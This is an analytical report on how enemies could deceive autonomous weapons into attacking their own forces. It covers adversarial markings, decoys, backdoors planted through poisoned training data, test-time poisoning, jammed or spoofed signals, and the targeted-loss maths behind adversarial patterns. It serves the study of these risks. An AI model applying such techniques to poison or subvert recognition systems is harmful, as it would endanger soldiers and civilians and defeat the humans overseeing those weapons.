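# Friendly fire caused by deceiving autonomous weapons

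## What is induced friendly fire, and how does an autonomous weapon choose a target?

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. It selects them from sensor data, so an enemy who can alter what the sensors pick up may be able to make it attack the forces that launched it. Suppose an army sends a drone over a strip of farmland to destroy enemy armoured vehicles. The drone carries no radio link because jamming is heavy. Three of the army's own troop carriers are driving back across the strip. The enemy has found a way to change what the drone's camera picks up, so the software labels the carriers as enemy vehicles and the drone attacks the first of them. No part of the drone has broken, and the enemy has not touched its controls.

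The attack on the carrier is friendly fire, meaning an attack on one's own or allied forces. Military writers also call this fratricide. It is *induced* because an enemy caused it on purpose by deceiving the weapon. The term also covers friendly fire caused by deceiving the people who rely on the weapon, such as an officer who approves a strike because a screen shows a hostile vehicle. This report calls the side that fields the weapon its owner and the side that tries to deceive it the enemy.

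The Pentagon has just dropped the term "friendly fire". On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 fighter went down in the Middle East after American forces fired on it, the latest of several such losses in the region. Two days later, chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced that the department would instead say "incorrect targeting", which he defined as "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units", as Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. Parnell explained that there is nothing friendly about friendly fire. Frank (2026), in *Pentagon Drops Term 'Friendly Fire' After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, finds it unclear whether the new term is more precise or only frames the event differently. It fits the drone case rather badly, because the drone applied its targeting rule correctly to false data.

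"Autonomous weapon" is the more disputed term. No one can agree on what it means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a workable scheme. It sorts weapons by what a person can still do once the machine is running. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for approval before each engagement. A supervised autonomous weapon carries on unless someone intervenes. A fully autonomous weapon is one that nobody can observe and correct in time. The last two types meet the definition above.

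For friendly fire, the practical difference between these types is how much damage the weapon can do before a person corrects it. Scharre's extreme case is a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until its ammunition runs out.

### Deception, accident and takeover

Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces. He writes that this could result from hacking, enemy manipulation of the weapon's behaviour, unexpected interactions with the environment, or malfunctions and software errors. Induced friendly fire is a form of enemy manipulation. The drone's attack would have been an accident if low sun or a software bug had caused it to misidentify the carriers, or a takeover if the enemy had broken into its command link and steered it into them.

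Hacking can either take a weapon over or deceive it. An intruder takes it over by issuing commands, and deceives it by corrupting its software during training so that it later picks the wrong target by itself.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Encryption protects a command link, and a drone with no link gives the enemy nothing to seize or jam. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's defence forces, has examined an intercepted Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals. But such a drone still has a camera that the enemy can deceive, and without a link it has no operator who might recognise the carriers. Ordinary testing leaves a similar gap, because it measures how often a weapon errs under conditions its engineers thought of, and an enemy will look for conditions they missed.

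Afterward, the owner may not be able to tell which of the three happened. Drones that fly without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, as Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). An army could easily record a successful deception as a malfunction.

### The targeting chain

The drone goes through six steps between light entering its lens and the explosion. Real systems merge some of these steps, but the logic is much the same across designs.

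**Sensor.** A camera turns the scene into a grid of brightness values. Other weapons use heat cameras, radar or radio receivers. At this point the machine has measurements from one angle at one moment, and its designers assume they fairly represent what is there.

**Detection.** The recognition model is trained software that finds objects in sensor data and labels them. In this step, it marks the regions of the image likely to contain something of interest. It learned to do this from example pictures in which people had marked the objects, so a detection means only that a region resembles those examples. The method assumes that the battlefield looks enough like the training pictures.

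To label each region, the model then scores it against a list of categories, such as "tank", "truck" and "troop carrier", and typically keeps the category with the highest score. The model can only assign categories on the list, so if nobody included combine harvesters, it may discard a harvester as background or label it a tank. A score of 0.93 for "tank" can be read as a 93 per cent chance that a tank is there only if engineers have checked the scores against real outcomes in similar conditions. Adversarial patterns, which are markings computed to make a model err, take effect at this step.

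A target category such as "troop carrier" doesn't specify which side the vehicle belongs to, so the designers or the commander need another way to tell friend from enemy. They can assume that only the enemy drives a particular model of vehicle, or that everyone in a given area is hostile. They can also have the weapon check for a friendly signal or a reported position, as in identification friend or foe (IFF), but this assumes that every friend has a working transmitter. Any of these assumptions may become false while the drone is in flight.

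**Engagement rule.** The owner decides in advance which categories the weapon may attack, in what area, during what hours, and above what score. The software can check these conditions exactly, but only against the results of the earlier steps. In the farmland case, the rule might be "enemy armoured vehicle, inside the strip, score above 0.8", and the mislabelled carriers would meet all three conditions.

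**Attack.** The drone steers towards the chosen object and tracks it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) explains that a drone with machine vision stores an image of the target and stays locked on even if the target moves. This assumes that the drone is still following the object it selected, which can also be wrong. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone lock on to an armoured vehicle, then veer off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

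In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person can independently check the result of the targeting rule before the attack. How much that person adds is disputed. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media for *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that the human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority.

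### Why "hostile" is not a visible property

A camera can record shape, colour, heat and movement, but whether the people in view are hostile to the weapon's owner depends on whose orders they follow and whether they are still fighting. Russia and Ukraine both went to war with Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, so tanks on opposite sides can look identical. A captured tank can also return to service for the other side with the same shape. A soldier who decides to surrender stops being a lawful target while still wearing the same uniform and standing in the same trench.

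The Ukrainian company DevDroid builds remotely controlled machine guns whose software detects people and tracks them automatically, but the guns have no automatic firing option because the company is concerned about friendly fire. Its representative Vadym, who withheld his surname, told the BBC that AI may fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one because both may be wearing the same uniform. He said the company can enable automatic firing, but it first wants more experience and more feedback from ground forces to learn when the feature is safe to use.

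This 2025 account comes from one company and concerns accidental confusion between soldiers who look alike. But a manufacturer has little commercial reason to understate what its guns can do, and an enemy who deliberately caused such confusion would make the problem worse.

Armies therefore add information that the scene lacks. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert cited by the Institute for the Study of War observed six Russian drones flying as a swarm, with wings of different colours so that they could recognise one another. Ukrainian drone crews use Mission Control, a planning application in the battlefield data system Delta, to avoid friendly fire. A camera can detect wing colours, but mud can hide them and an enemy can copy them. A shared plan is harder to copy, but it helps only if it is current and the weapon or its crew can access it.

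### False positives and false negatives

A recognition model produces a false positive when it labels a non-target as a target, and a false negative when it misses a target or labels it as something else. If the weapon acts on the model's labels, there are four possible outcomes, leaving civilians aside.

| | Attacked | Spared |
|---|---|---|
| **Foe** | Intended result | False negative: the enemy survives |
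| **Friend** | False positive: friendly fire | Intended result |

To induce friendly fire, an enemy needs to cause a false positive in which the weapon mistakes its owner's forces for a target. A drone that mistakes a tree for a target has also made a false positive, but the result is a wasted drone rather than friendly fire. An enemy who wants to hide needs a false negative, in which the weapon fails to recognize a real target.

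The owner can raise the score at which the weapon attacks, which spares more friends but lets more enemies go. The share of attacks that hit friends also depends on how many vehicles of each side are in the area. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model labels 90 per cent of hostile vehicles correctly and mistakes 2 per cent of friendly ones for hostile, and that the weapon attacks everything labelled hostile. In an area with 100 vehicles from each side, it will hit 90 enemies and 2 friends on average, so about 2 per cent of its attacks are friendly fire. In an area with 10 hostile vehicles and 190 friendly ones, the same weapon at the same setting will hit 9 enemies and 3.8 friends on average, so the share rises to about 30 per cent. An enemy using deception tries to raise the 2 per cent error rate much further for the friendly vehicles it chooses.

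### Autonomy in combat by late 2026

Most of the autonomy in use covers only the end of an attack. A person picks the target, and the drone locks on and flies the last few hundred metres alone. This guidance has improved quickly. In May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described a trial of seven companies' drones in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The drones had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven succeeded in at least two of three attempts. Successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and the ministry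 stressed that a human still decides on each strike. The pass criteria it listed cover finding and hitting the vehicle but not telling a friendly vehicle from a hostile one, presumably because that remains the pilot's job.

Reports of drones that choose their own targets are fewer and less certain. The best known concerns a test near Bakhmut in mid-2024, which became public in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which describes the test as a one-off, ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. "Everything it sees will be killed," the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist*. Operators had no video from the drones and later flew other drones over the area to see what the first ones had hit. Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account, and Kyiv has not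 confirmed it.

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages, UNITED24 Media reports, although the country has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons as such. Even so, Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, had been used in trial strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production, according to *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*.

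The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians at a petrol station. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*, investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones' wreckage, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to the station and pick its final target alone. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) writes that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in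 the loop.

The United States is reorganising its forces around autonomous weapons. A Pentagon memo has set near-term deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

According to published accounts, neither the Bakhmut drones nor the one in Zaporizhzhia could tell friend from foe by sight. A propane tank's appearance doesn't show which side owns it, and "everything it sees" includes anyone there. In both cases, the people who launched the drones distinguished friend from foe in advance by choosing where to send them. That works as long as the drone is where its owner thinks it is and no friendly soldier has moved into the area.

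## How could an enemy turn the weapon on its owner's forces?

An enemy who can deceive a drone may only want to hide its own tanks or trick the drone into striking an empty barn, both of which are easier than causing friendly fire. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) sorts the possible aims into five. Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, drew up the list to work out which side is responsible for the resulting harm, but it also helps in judging how hard each aim is to achieve.

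### Five aims

What Kwik calls a military false positive, in which the weapon labels its owner's forces as a target, is the same thing as induced friendly fire. His example is a model that someone has corrupted in training so that it classifies the owner's tanks as enemy tanks. He also includes cases where an operator with a distorted picture of the battlefield approves a strike on their own side's compound.

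In a civilian false positive, the enemy tricks the weapon into attacking civilians, to break their morale or to discredit the weapon's owner. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a later essay by Kwik for the Lieber Institute, gives a fictional example. A market vendor in an occupied town hands out turtle figurines with a pattern on the shell. The occupier's sentry guns mistake the figurines for rifles and kill dozens of villagers on their way home. The figurines are modelled on a real turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed in 2017, which Google's image classifier labelled a rifle however they turned it.

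An enemy who wants an agnostic false positive doesn't care what the weapon hits, as long as it isn't the intended target. Kwik cites a precedent from the Second World War, when Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led German crews to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets, wherever else they fell.

An enemy causes a false negative to protect its own forces, for instance by making the model label them "civilian". The least specific aim is a random drop, meaning any loss of accuracy. Smoke has this effect on a guided bomb, which may still hit its target or may land in a field or a town. If the errors accumulate, the owner may withdraw the weapon, which may have been the enemy's only goal.

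Kwik argues that the more specific the enemy's aim, the harder it is to achieve and the less the enemy can rely on achieving it. He draws on a 2018 paper by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, computer scientists mostly at Google. The paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, separates attacks that need one particular error from attacks that succeed with any error.

To hide a hostile tank from the farmland drone, the enemy needs the model to label the tank as something the drone may not attack, or to give it a score of 0.8 or less. To make the drone attack a friendly troop carrier, the enemy needs the model to give the carrier a hostile label with a score above 0.8 while the carrier is inside the strip during the permitted hours. Suppose, with invented figures, that a marking makes the model mislabel a vehicle on half of the drone's passes, that a fifth of the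 wrong labels are hostile, and that half of those score above 0.8. The marking would then cause an attack on a friendly carrier on only 5 per cent of passes. It would hide a hostile tank on at least 45 per cent, because only one wrong label in ten would still be hostile and score above 0.8.

Friendly fire is also conspicuous, whereas an army may not realize that its drones have overlooked a hidden tank. Kwik writes that an enemy who wants the drones to spare its own soldiers and attack their owner's would perhaps need to plant a fault that stays inactive until triggered. Otherwise the owner would notice early on that "its systems tend to blow each other up".

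Kwik offers no measurements for this ranking, and it probably holds less well for some weapons than for others. If a model has only a few categories, a wrong label has a fair chance of being the harmful one. The mix of forces matters too. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives the example of American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003. In the first 30 days they faced nine ballistic missile attacks while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, a ratio that a Pentagon advisory board's task force put at about 4,000 friends to each enemy. An enemy who merely made such batteries less accurate would therefore probably endanger mostly friendly aircraft.

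From what is known, Chinese military training seems to focus on the easier aims. In *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, Singer and Graham (2025) describe troops learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed poisoned data to an opponent's systems. They describe the goal as making the enemy's AI "chase phantoms and miss the real threat". In Kwik's terms, these errors are agnostic false positives and false negatives.

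### What the enemy has to know

An enemy can deceive a machine learning system without breaking into it. Waltzman and Szayna (2019) point out in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* that exposing the system to misleading inputs from outside is enough. Armies also tend to send autonomous weapons where the enemy can do this. Alhajjar (2022) observes in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for NATO's air power centre, that such weapons are most attractive in contested areas because soldiers face the most risk there, and that the enemy also has the most control over the environment in those areas.

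Knowing what will mislead the model is harder. Gilmer and colleagues describe attackers ranging from those who know the model's internals and training data to those who can only submit inputs and read the labels that come back. An enemy facing a drone in flight usually has even less access. As Kwik notes in his Lieber Institute essay, it can see whether the drone attacked but not which label the model produced.

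An attacker without access to the weapon's model usually trains a substitute, designs the deception against it, and hopes that the real model makes the same mistake. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, tested this on a small image-recognition model. The model's accuracy fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18 per cent when the attacker had only a substitute. Keeping the model secret therefore seems to protect its owner very little, but the test counted every wrong label as a success. Attackers who need one chosen label do worse without access to the model, according to *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025), though it states this as a general rule, not a finding about weapons.

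The owner can't rely on secrecy for long. Drones come down in enemy territory, and Ukrainian specialists already take captured Russian ones apart. A drone that recognises targets without a radio link has to carry its model on board, so an enemy who captures one may be able to study the model directly instead of guessing how it works.

### A marking on the owner's vehicles

The most direct way is to put a marking on a friendly vehicle that makes the model label it hostile. After that error, every later step works as designed. Alhajjar warns that an autonomous weapon might take friendly combat vehicles for enemy ones. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, likewise expect that an enemy might induce friendly fire by manipulating the objects a weapon perceives. Neither article explains how the enemy would apply the manipulation to a friendly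 vehicle.

This gap is serious because civilians in Kwik's story accept the turtles as free gifts, whereas a troop carrier is surrounded by armed people who know it well. An enemy would have to get the marking onto the vehicle without them noticing, and it would then have to survive mud, repainting, camouflage nets and the crew's daily checks. The marking must also be large enough for the drone's camera to resolve, and the size it needs grows with distance, as Zhang and colleagues found with patterns meant to hide a vehicle.

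The change an enemy makes to deceive the weapon can be visible. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic attack that required a change no person could detect and found no compelling example. In many settings the change only has to avoid raising suspicion, and a crew might well overlook a mark that seems to have an ordinary explanation.

A harder objection is that an enemy has easier ways to attack a troop carrier than marking it to draw friendly fire. Researchers have often studied subtle stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. By inference, the same reasoning applies to troop carriers, since someone who can reach the vehicle unobserved can disable it or report its position to artillery. Marking it is worthwhile only if the enemy particularly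 wants the mistrust that friendly fire spreads, or wants to hide its part in the loss.

An enemy might deceive a weapon's recognition system by shining light on an object it cannot touch. Amoroso and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed the light on a stop sign and a recognition system misclassified it as a speed limit sign. But that sign was fixed on a street, and an enemy close enough to light up a moving troop carrier is probably close enough to shoot at it.

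### A marking or disguise on the enemy's own vehicles

The enemy can paint its own vehicles whenever it likes, so the placement problem disappears. If the model labels a hostile tank as friendly, or fails to detect it, the drone does not attack it. This is again a failure of the labelling step or the friend-or-foe check after it, but it is a false negative, and the drone has not attacked any friendly soldiers. Camouflage and false colours have given armies the same protection for centuries.

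When an enemy disguises its tanks as friendly, friendly fire can result only from how the owner responds. This is inference, since none of these sources describes the whole sequence. Suppose the owner's vehicles carry a coloured panel that the software treats as a sign of a friend, and the enemy copies it. The weapon spares the enemy's tanks, which then kill some of the owner's soldiers. The owner may respond by telling the software to ignore the panel, so its own vehicles lose the protection the panel gave them. Or engineers may retrain the model on pictures of the disguised tanks and accidentally teach it that the panel marks a target.

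The enemy doesn't control the decision or its timing, and mistrust could just as easily have the opposite result. Kwik's essay lists loss of faith in the system among the benefits an enemy might seek, but in that case the owner withdraws the weapons from the front line, so they can no longer hit anyone.

### A decoy near friendly troops

Decoys are much older than machine learning. In 1944, an American unit impersonated larger formations with inflatable tanks and recorded sound. In the Vietnam War, communist soldiers played vehicle noises next to microphones that American aircraft had dropped along their trails, and computer-directed bombers attacked empty jungle. The Chinese exercise described in Singer and Graham's Defense One article also involved decoys. One force fired on what it took for the other's artillery and plumes rose from the batteries, but the apparent success turned out to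 be a trap.

The enemy needs to know roughly what the weapon's sensors look for, but little about its model. Zhang and colleagues left the study of decoys to later work, but they expect decoys mainly to overwhelm the people who review detections, at least until the owner starts ignoring the AI. They also think simpler deceptions are often cheaper and more effective than adversarial patterns.

A decoy normally produces an agnostic false positive. It causes friendly fire only if it stands so close to friendly troops that an attack on it also hits them, so the enemy must know where those troops are and get near them. In such an attack, the recognition model mistakes the decoy for a target, and the engagement rule fails to keep the attack away from friendly troops. Troops who spot a dummy tank beside their position can destroy it or report it, but a report helps only if someone can still contact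 the weapon or stop the next launch.

A decoy can also imitate a hostile act. Waltzman and Szayna imagine an American tank brigade whose scout drones use computer vision to find targets. The enemy tricks the system into labelling grenade flashes as cannon fire, and the tank crews shoot at comrades two miles away. Six soldiers die, and the brigade loses five tanks and five fighting vehicles. The scenario adapts a real battle in which tank crews made a similar mistake without automated vision, so the role of computer vision is conjecture.

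### A trigger for a planted fault

An enemy using a backdoor does most of the work before the weapon exists, by planting a fault in its model during training. The model behaves normally in tests and mislabels objects only when a chosen trigger is in view. Kwik writes that a sophisticated enemy could in theory "order" a weapon to fire at friendly forces in this way, without touching or hacking it on the battlefield.

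The enemy needs access to the training data, the people who label it, or an existing model that the developer reuses. Kwik notes that some developers leave openings by gathering pictures from the internet without checking where they came from, hiring non-experts to label them, or adapting models that others have trained. Even the Pentagon has used gig-economy workers to label data for its drones. An enemy with access may need to corrupt only part of the data to turn the weapon on its owner's forces.

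An enemy may still be able to corrupt a weapon's model after the weapon leaves the factory. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) examines models that keep adjusting to new data while in use. The attacker wants the model to give one chosen label to every input that carries a trigger and to treat all other inputs as before, so that the change looks like ordinary adaptation. A weapon that learned in the field would presumably be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

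A backdoor makes the chosen error more reliable, but the trigger still has to be in view when the weapon's sensors are pointed at a friendly vehicle. If friendly vehicles commonly carry the trigger, trials will probably reveal the backdoor, for the reason Kwik gives about weapons that blow each other up. Otherwise, someone has to put the trigger where the sensors will detect it. The enemy also has to plant the backdoor without knowing when or where the owner will use the weapon.

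### False signals and false positions

Some weapons check for a friendly radio signal before attacking. An enemy can jam the signal by knowing which frequencies to block and where, without knowing anything about the recognition model. If the owner's engagement rule treats silence as a sign of hostility, a friendly vehicle whose reply is jammed becomes a target. Jamming alone isn't enough if the rule requires other evidence.

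Imitating the friendly signal is harder, because the enemy needs a reply that the weapon will accept, and success only protects the enemy's own vehicle. Any friendly fire would again come from the owner's reaction. False messages inside a group of weapons are more dangerous. In the Lieber Institute essay, Kwik describes intruder drones that join a swarm conducting surveillance and send it spoofed messages, which could corrupt its targeting. He classes this as a random drop, because neither side may be able to predict how the swarm will respond.

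False navigation signals can make a weapon attack its own side even when its recognition model identifies the target correctly. A drone that takes its position from satellites may accept a stronger false signal and miscalculate where it is. It then finds a real armoured vehicle behind friendly lines and attacks, because the false position makes the vehicle pass the engagement rule's area check. The drones at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia relied only on geography to separate friend from foe, so a weapon used in the same way would have no other protection against this error.

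Steering the drone onto a particular friendly unit is much harder than sending it off course. The enemy would have to know where the drone and the unit are and how the drone will respond, and a drone that also navigates by landmarks may not respond at all. Most attempts would probably miss.

### Misleading the person who approves the strike

With a semi-autonomous weapon, the enemy must also keep the human operator from catching the error. It can deceive the sensors that feed the operator's screen, or break into the owner's network and manipulate the system from there. Zhang and colleagues note that an intruder in the network can also launch more destructive attacks. Quiet manipulation, however, may let the intruder stay undiscovered.

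How much protection a human operator provides depends on what the operator can see. An adversarial pattern that makes the model label a friendly carrier hostile may leave the carrier looking ordinary to an operator with a clear camera image. An operator who sees only a red symbol on a map has nothing to check the model's label against before approving it. A good decoy can mislead the model and either operator. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about a checkpoint with a face-recognition camera and a guard, where an impostor would choose a disguise that also fools the guard over glasses that fool only the camera. A human check may therefore lead the enemy to use ordinary disguise instead of adversarial patterns.

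A system's explanation for how it identified a target doesn't establish whether the identification is correct. Amoroso and colleagues describe a slightly altered picture of a truck that a classifier still labelled correctly, although its explanation module attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky behind the truck. To cause friendly fire, an enemy would need to produce a wrong label with a convincing explanation, which that experiment did not do.

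Commanders also rely on software that recommends targets or summarises reports, and Waltzman and Szayna warn that deceiving it could cause friendly fire or send troops into an ambush. Kwik adds that an enemy might poison the language model behind a chat assistant so that it gives biased advice. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. That claim fits attacks on advisory software better than it fits the planted fault, which has no close counterpart in a soldier's training.

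The table compares the routes. Its last two columns rest largely on inference from the targeting chain.

| Route | Access and knowledge needed | Likely effect | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking on the owner's vehicles | Reaching the vehicles; good knowledge of the model | Friendly fire, if the model gives the chosen label | Crews and mechanics |
| Marking or disguise on the enemy's vehicles | No access to the owner's side; some knowledge of the model or of friendly markings | The enemy is safe from the weapon; friendly fire only through the owner's reaction | Troops who meet the spared vehicles |
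| Decoy near friendly troops | Getting close to them; rough knowledge of the sensors | A wasted attack; friendly fire if troops are close enough | The troops nearby |
| Trigger for a planted fault | Training data, labels or a reused model; later, a way to show the trigger | Friendly fire at a moment the enemy chooses | Developers before fielding; hardly anyone afterwards |
| Blocked friendly signal | A jammer in range; knowledge of the frequencies | Friendly fire, if the rule treats silence as hostile | Radio operators who detect the jamming |
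| False friendly signal | A transmitter and a reply the weapon accepts | The enemy is safe from the weapon | Troops who meet the spared vehicles |
| False navigation signal | A transmitter in range; to aim the error, the positions of drone and troops | Usually a miss; friendly fire if the drone strays over friends | Other users of satellite navigation nearby |
| Misleading the approver | The sensors or network behind the operator's screen | A strike on friends that a person has approved | An approver with a separate source of information |

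## Why can a pattern make a recognition model name the wrong thing?

Markings and planted faults both change the result of the calculation that turns pixels into labels. A computer stores a colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high as a list of about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. A recognition model multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through further layers that do much the same. The last layer produces one score per label.

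During training, the software compares the model's scores with the correct labels on example pictures and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels score higher. The model can therefore come to rely on any regularity in the pixels that helps on the examples, including ones that no person would notice. Training does not favour the tracks, hull and turret that a soldier would look for.

### How small changes add up

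Suppose a toy model has a single layer and 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1. Every weight is either plus 1 or minus 1, and the score for "tank" is the sum of each input times its weight. If an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by 0.01, each change adds 0.01 to the score, so the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If "truck" had been ahead by 60 points and its own score did not change, "tank" now wins by 40. Each input has moved by only one per cent of its range, which a person would hardly notice.

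Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 1 point. A model can therefore work well despite dust or a grainy image and still fail on a computed pattern that is no stronger.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give a general formula for this effect. With n inputs, an average weight of size m, and a limit of ε on the change to each input, the score can grow by ε × m × n. A larger picture has more inputs, so its score can grow more even though the limit on each change stays the same. They tested this on a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. When they altered the digits, the model's error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent, though a person could still read them.

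Real recognition models have many layers and are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same sum to apply. This became one of the most widely accepted explanations, though the evidence against it is fairly strong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes between a picture and its altered version, and found the output markedly less linear in that direction than in a random one. The toy example shows how small changes can have a large effect, but it can't fully explain a modern network's mistakes.

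A rival explanation is that models learn "non-robust features", patterns that help to separate the categories but that a slight change can reverse. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews this explanation among several others. Researchers have supported it by training working classifiers on only adversarial pictures, which would be impossible if the patterns in them were meaningless noise. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), found no consensus on the cause. The cause matters to a weapon's owner because, if the weakness comes from the training pictures, separately built models that learned from similar pictures will probably share it.

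### Any error, or one chosen error

To compute a pattern, an attacker needs a measure of how wrong the model is. Training already supplies one, called the loss. It is low when the model gives a label a high score and high when it doesn't. Write x for the original picture, δ for the change, and L for the loss. Within some limit on the size of δ, the attacker has two possible objectives:

- For an untargeted error, make L(x + δ, true label) as large as possible.
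- For a targeted error, make L(x + δ, chosen label) as small as possible.

An untargeted attack is meant to make the model give any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is meant to make it give a particular one. Inducing friendly fire usually requires a targeted attack.

The set of all possible pictures is like a map on which each label has its own territory. An untargeted pattern only has to move a picture across the nearest border. For simple linear models, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that such a pattern exists whenever a picture is closer to the model's border than to the true one, because the label then changes before the object really does. A targeted pattern has to move the picture into one particular territory, which may be far away. If the weapon also requires a score above 0.8, the pattern has to move the picture well inside the territory.

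In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered one photograph of a fish along two directions and recorded which of 1,000 labels each of five models gave at every point. No model gave more than 21 labels, so an attacker confined to those directions could not have produced at least 979 of them. But a picture can vary in many thousands of directions. When the researchers searched without that restriction, on a model they knew completely, they got the chosen label for all 100 test pictures. The difficulty of a targeted error therefore depends heavily on what the attacker knows.

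### The turtle

Those pictures were digital files, which an attacker can change pixel by pixel. An enemy facing a drone can change only the object, and doesn't choose the angle or light in which the drone's camera photographs it. Patterns computed for one picture often stop working after a slight turn or a change in brightness.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by lowering the average loss on the chosen label over many simulated views of the same object, rather than the loss for one picture. The attacker minimises E[L(c(x + δ), chosen label)], where c is one combination of angle, distance and light, and E is the average over all of them. The resulting pattern is a compromise that works fairly well in most views.

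Researchers chose the label "rifle" at random and computed a shell pattern intended to make an image classifier give that label to a toy-like turtle. They made the turtle on a colour 3D printer and took 100 photographs of it from different angles. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in only 2. It correctly labelled a turtle printed with an ordinary shell every time. The method worked less well on a baseball patterned to pass for an espresso, which the classifier labelled "espresso" in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31, and labelled correctly in 10.

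The classifier was InceptionV3, a standard, freely available model whose workings the team knew completely, and not Google's image service, as the story is often told. The team deceived Google's cloud service in a separate project with flat images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019). The same article suggests that adversarial data might steer guided missiles back toward friendly targets, but neither project tested this.

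When the model didn't label the turtle a rifle, the most common wrong labels were "revolver" and "holster". If an enemy wants a friendly carrier labelled as one type of hostile tank and the model makes a similar near miss, naming another hostile type, the weapon may attack anyway.

The wider the range of views a pattern has to cover, the more it generally has to change the object, and Athalye and colleagues note that with enough variation no pattern will work. They could choose the distances and backgrounds for their turtle, but an enemy would have to guess them for a moving vehicle.

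### Hiding, inventing and relabelling

The turtle's classifier gave one label to a whole photograph. A weapon normally needs a detector, which puts a box around each object and labels it separately, so more can go wrong. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes patterns that hide an object from the detector, make it report an object that isn't there, or change the label of an object it still detects.

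Relabelling is the most direct way to cause friendly fire. The detector still draws its box around the real vehicle, so the weapon has an accurate position for something it now classes as hostile. In *TOG* (2020), the detector drew the same boxes as before but labelled both objects in the picture "bus", with at least 95 per cent confidence.

A fabricated object sends the weapon to a place where there is nothing to hit, so, as with a decoy, it harms friendly troops only if they are nearby. Hiding an object normally protects it, but the engagement rule can create one exception, which none of these studies tested. If the weapon attacks every armoured vehicle that doesn't carry a friendly panel, a pattern that stops the model from detecting the panel exposes the friendly vehicle carrying it to attack.

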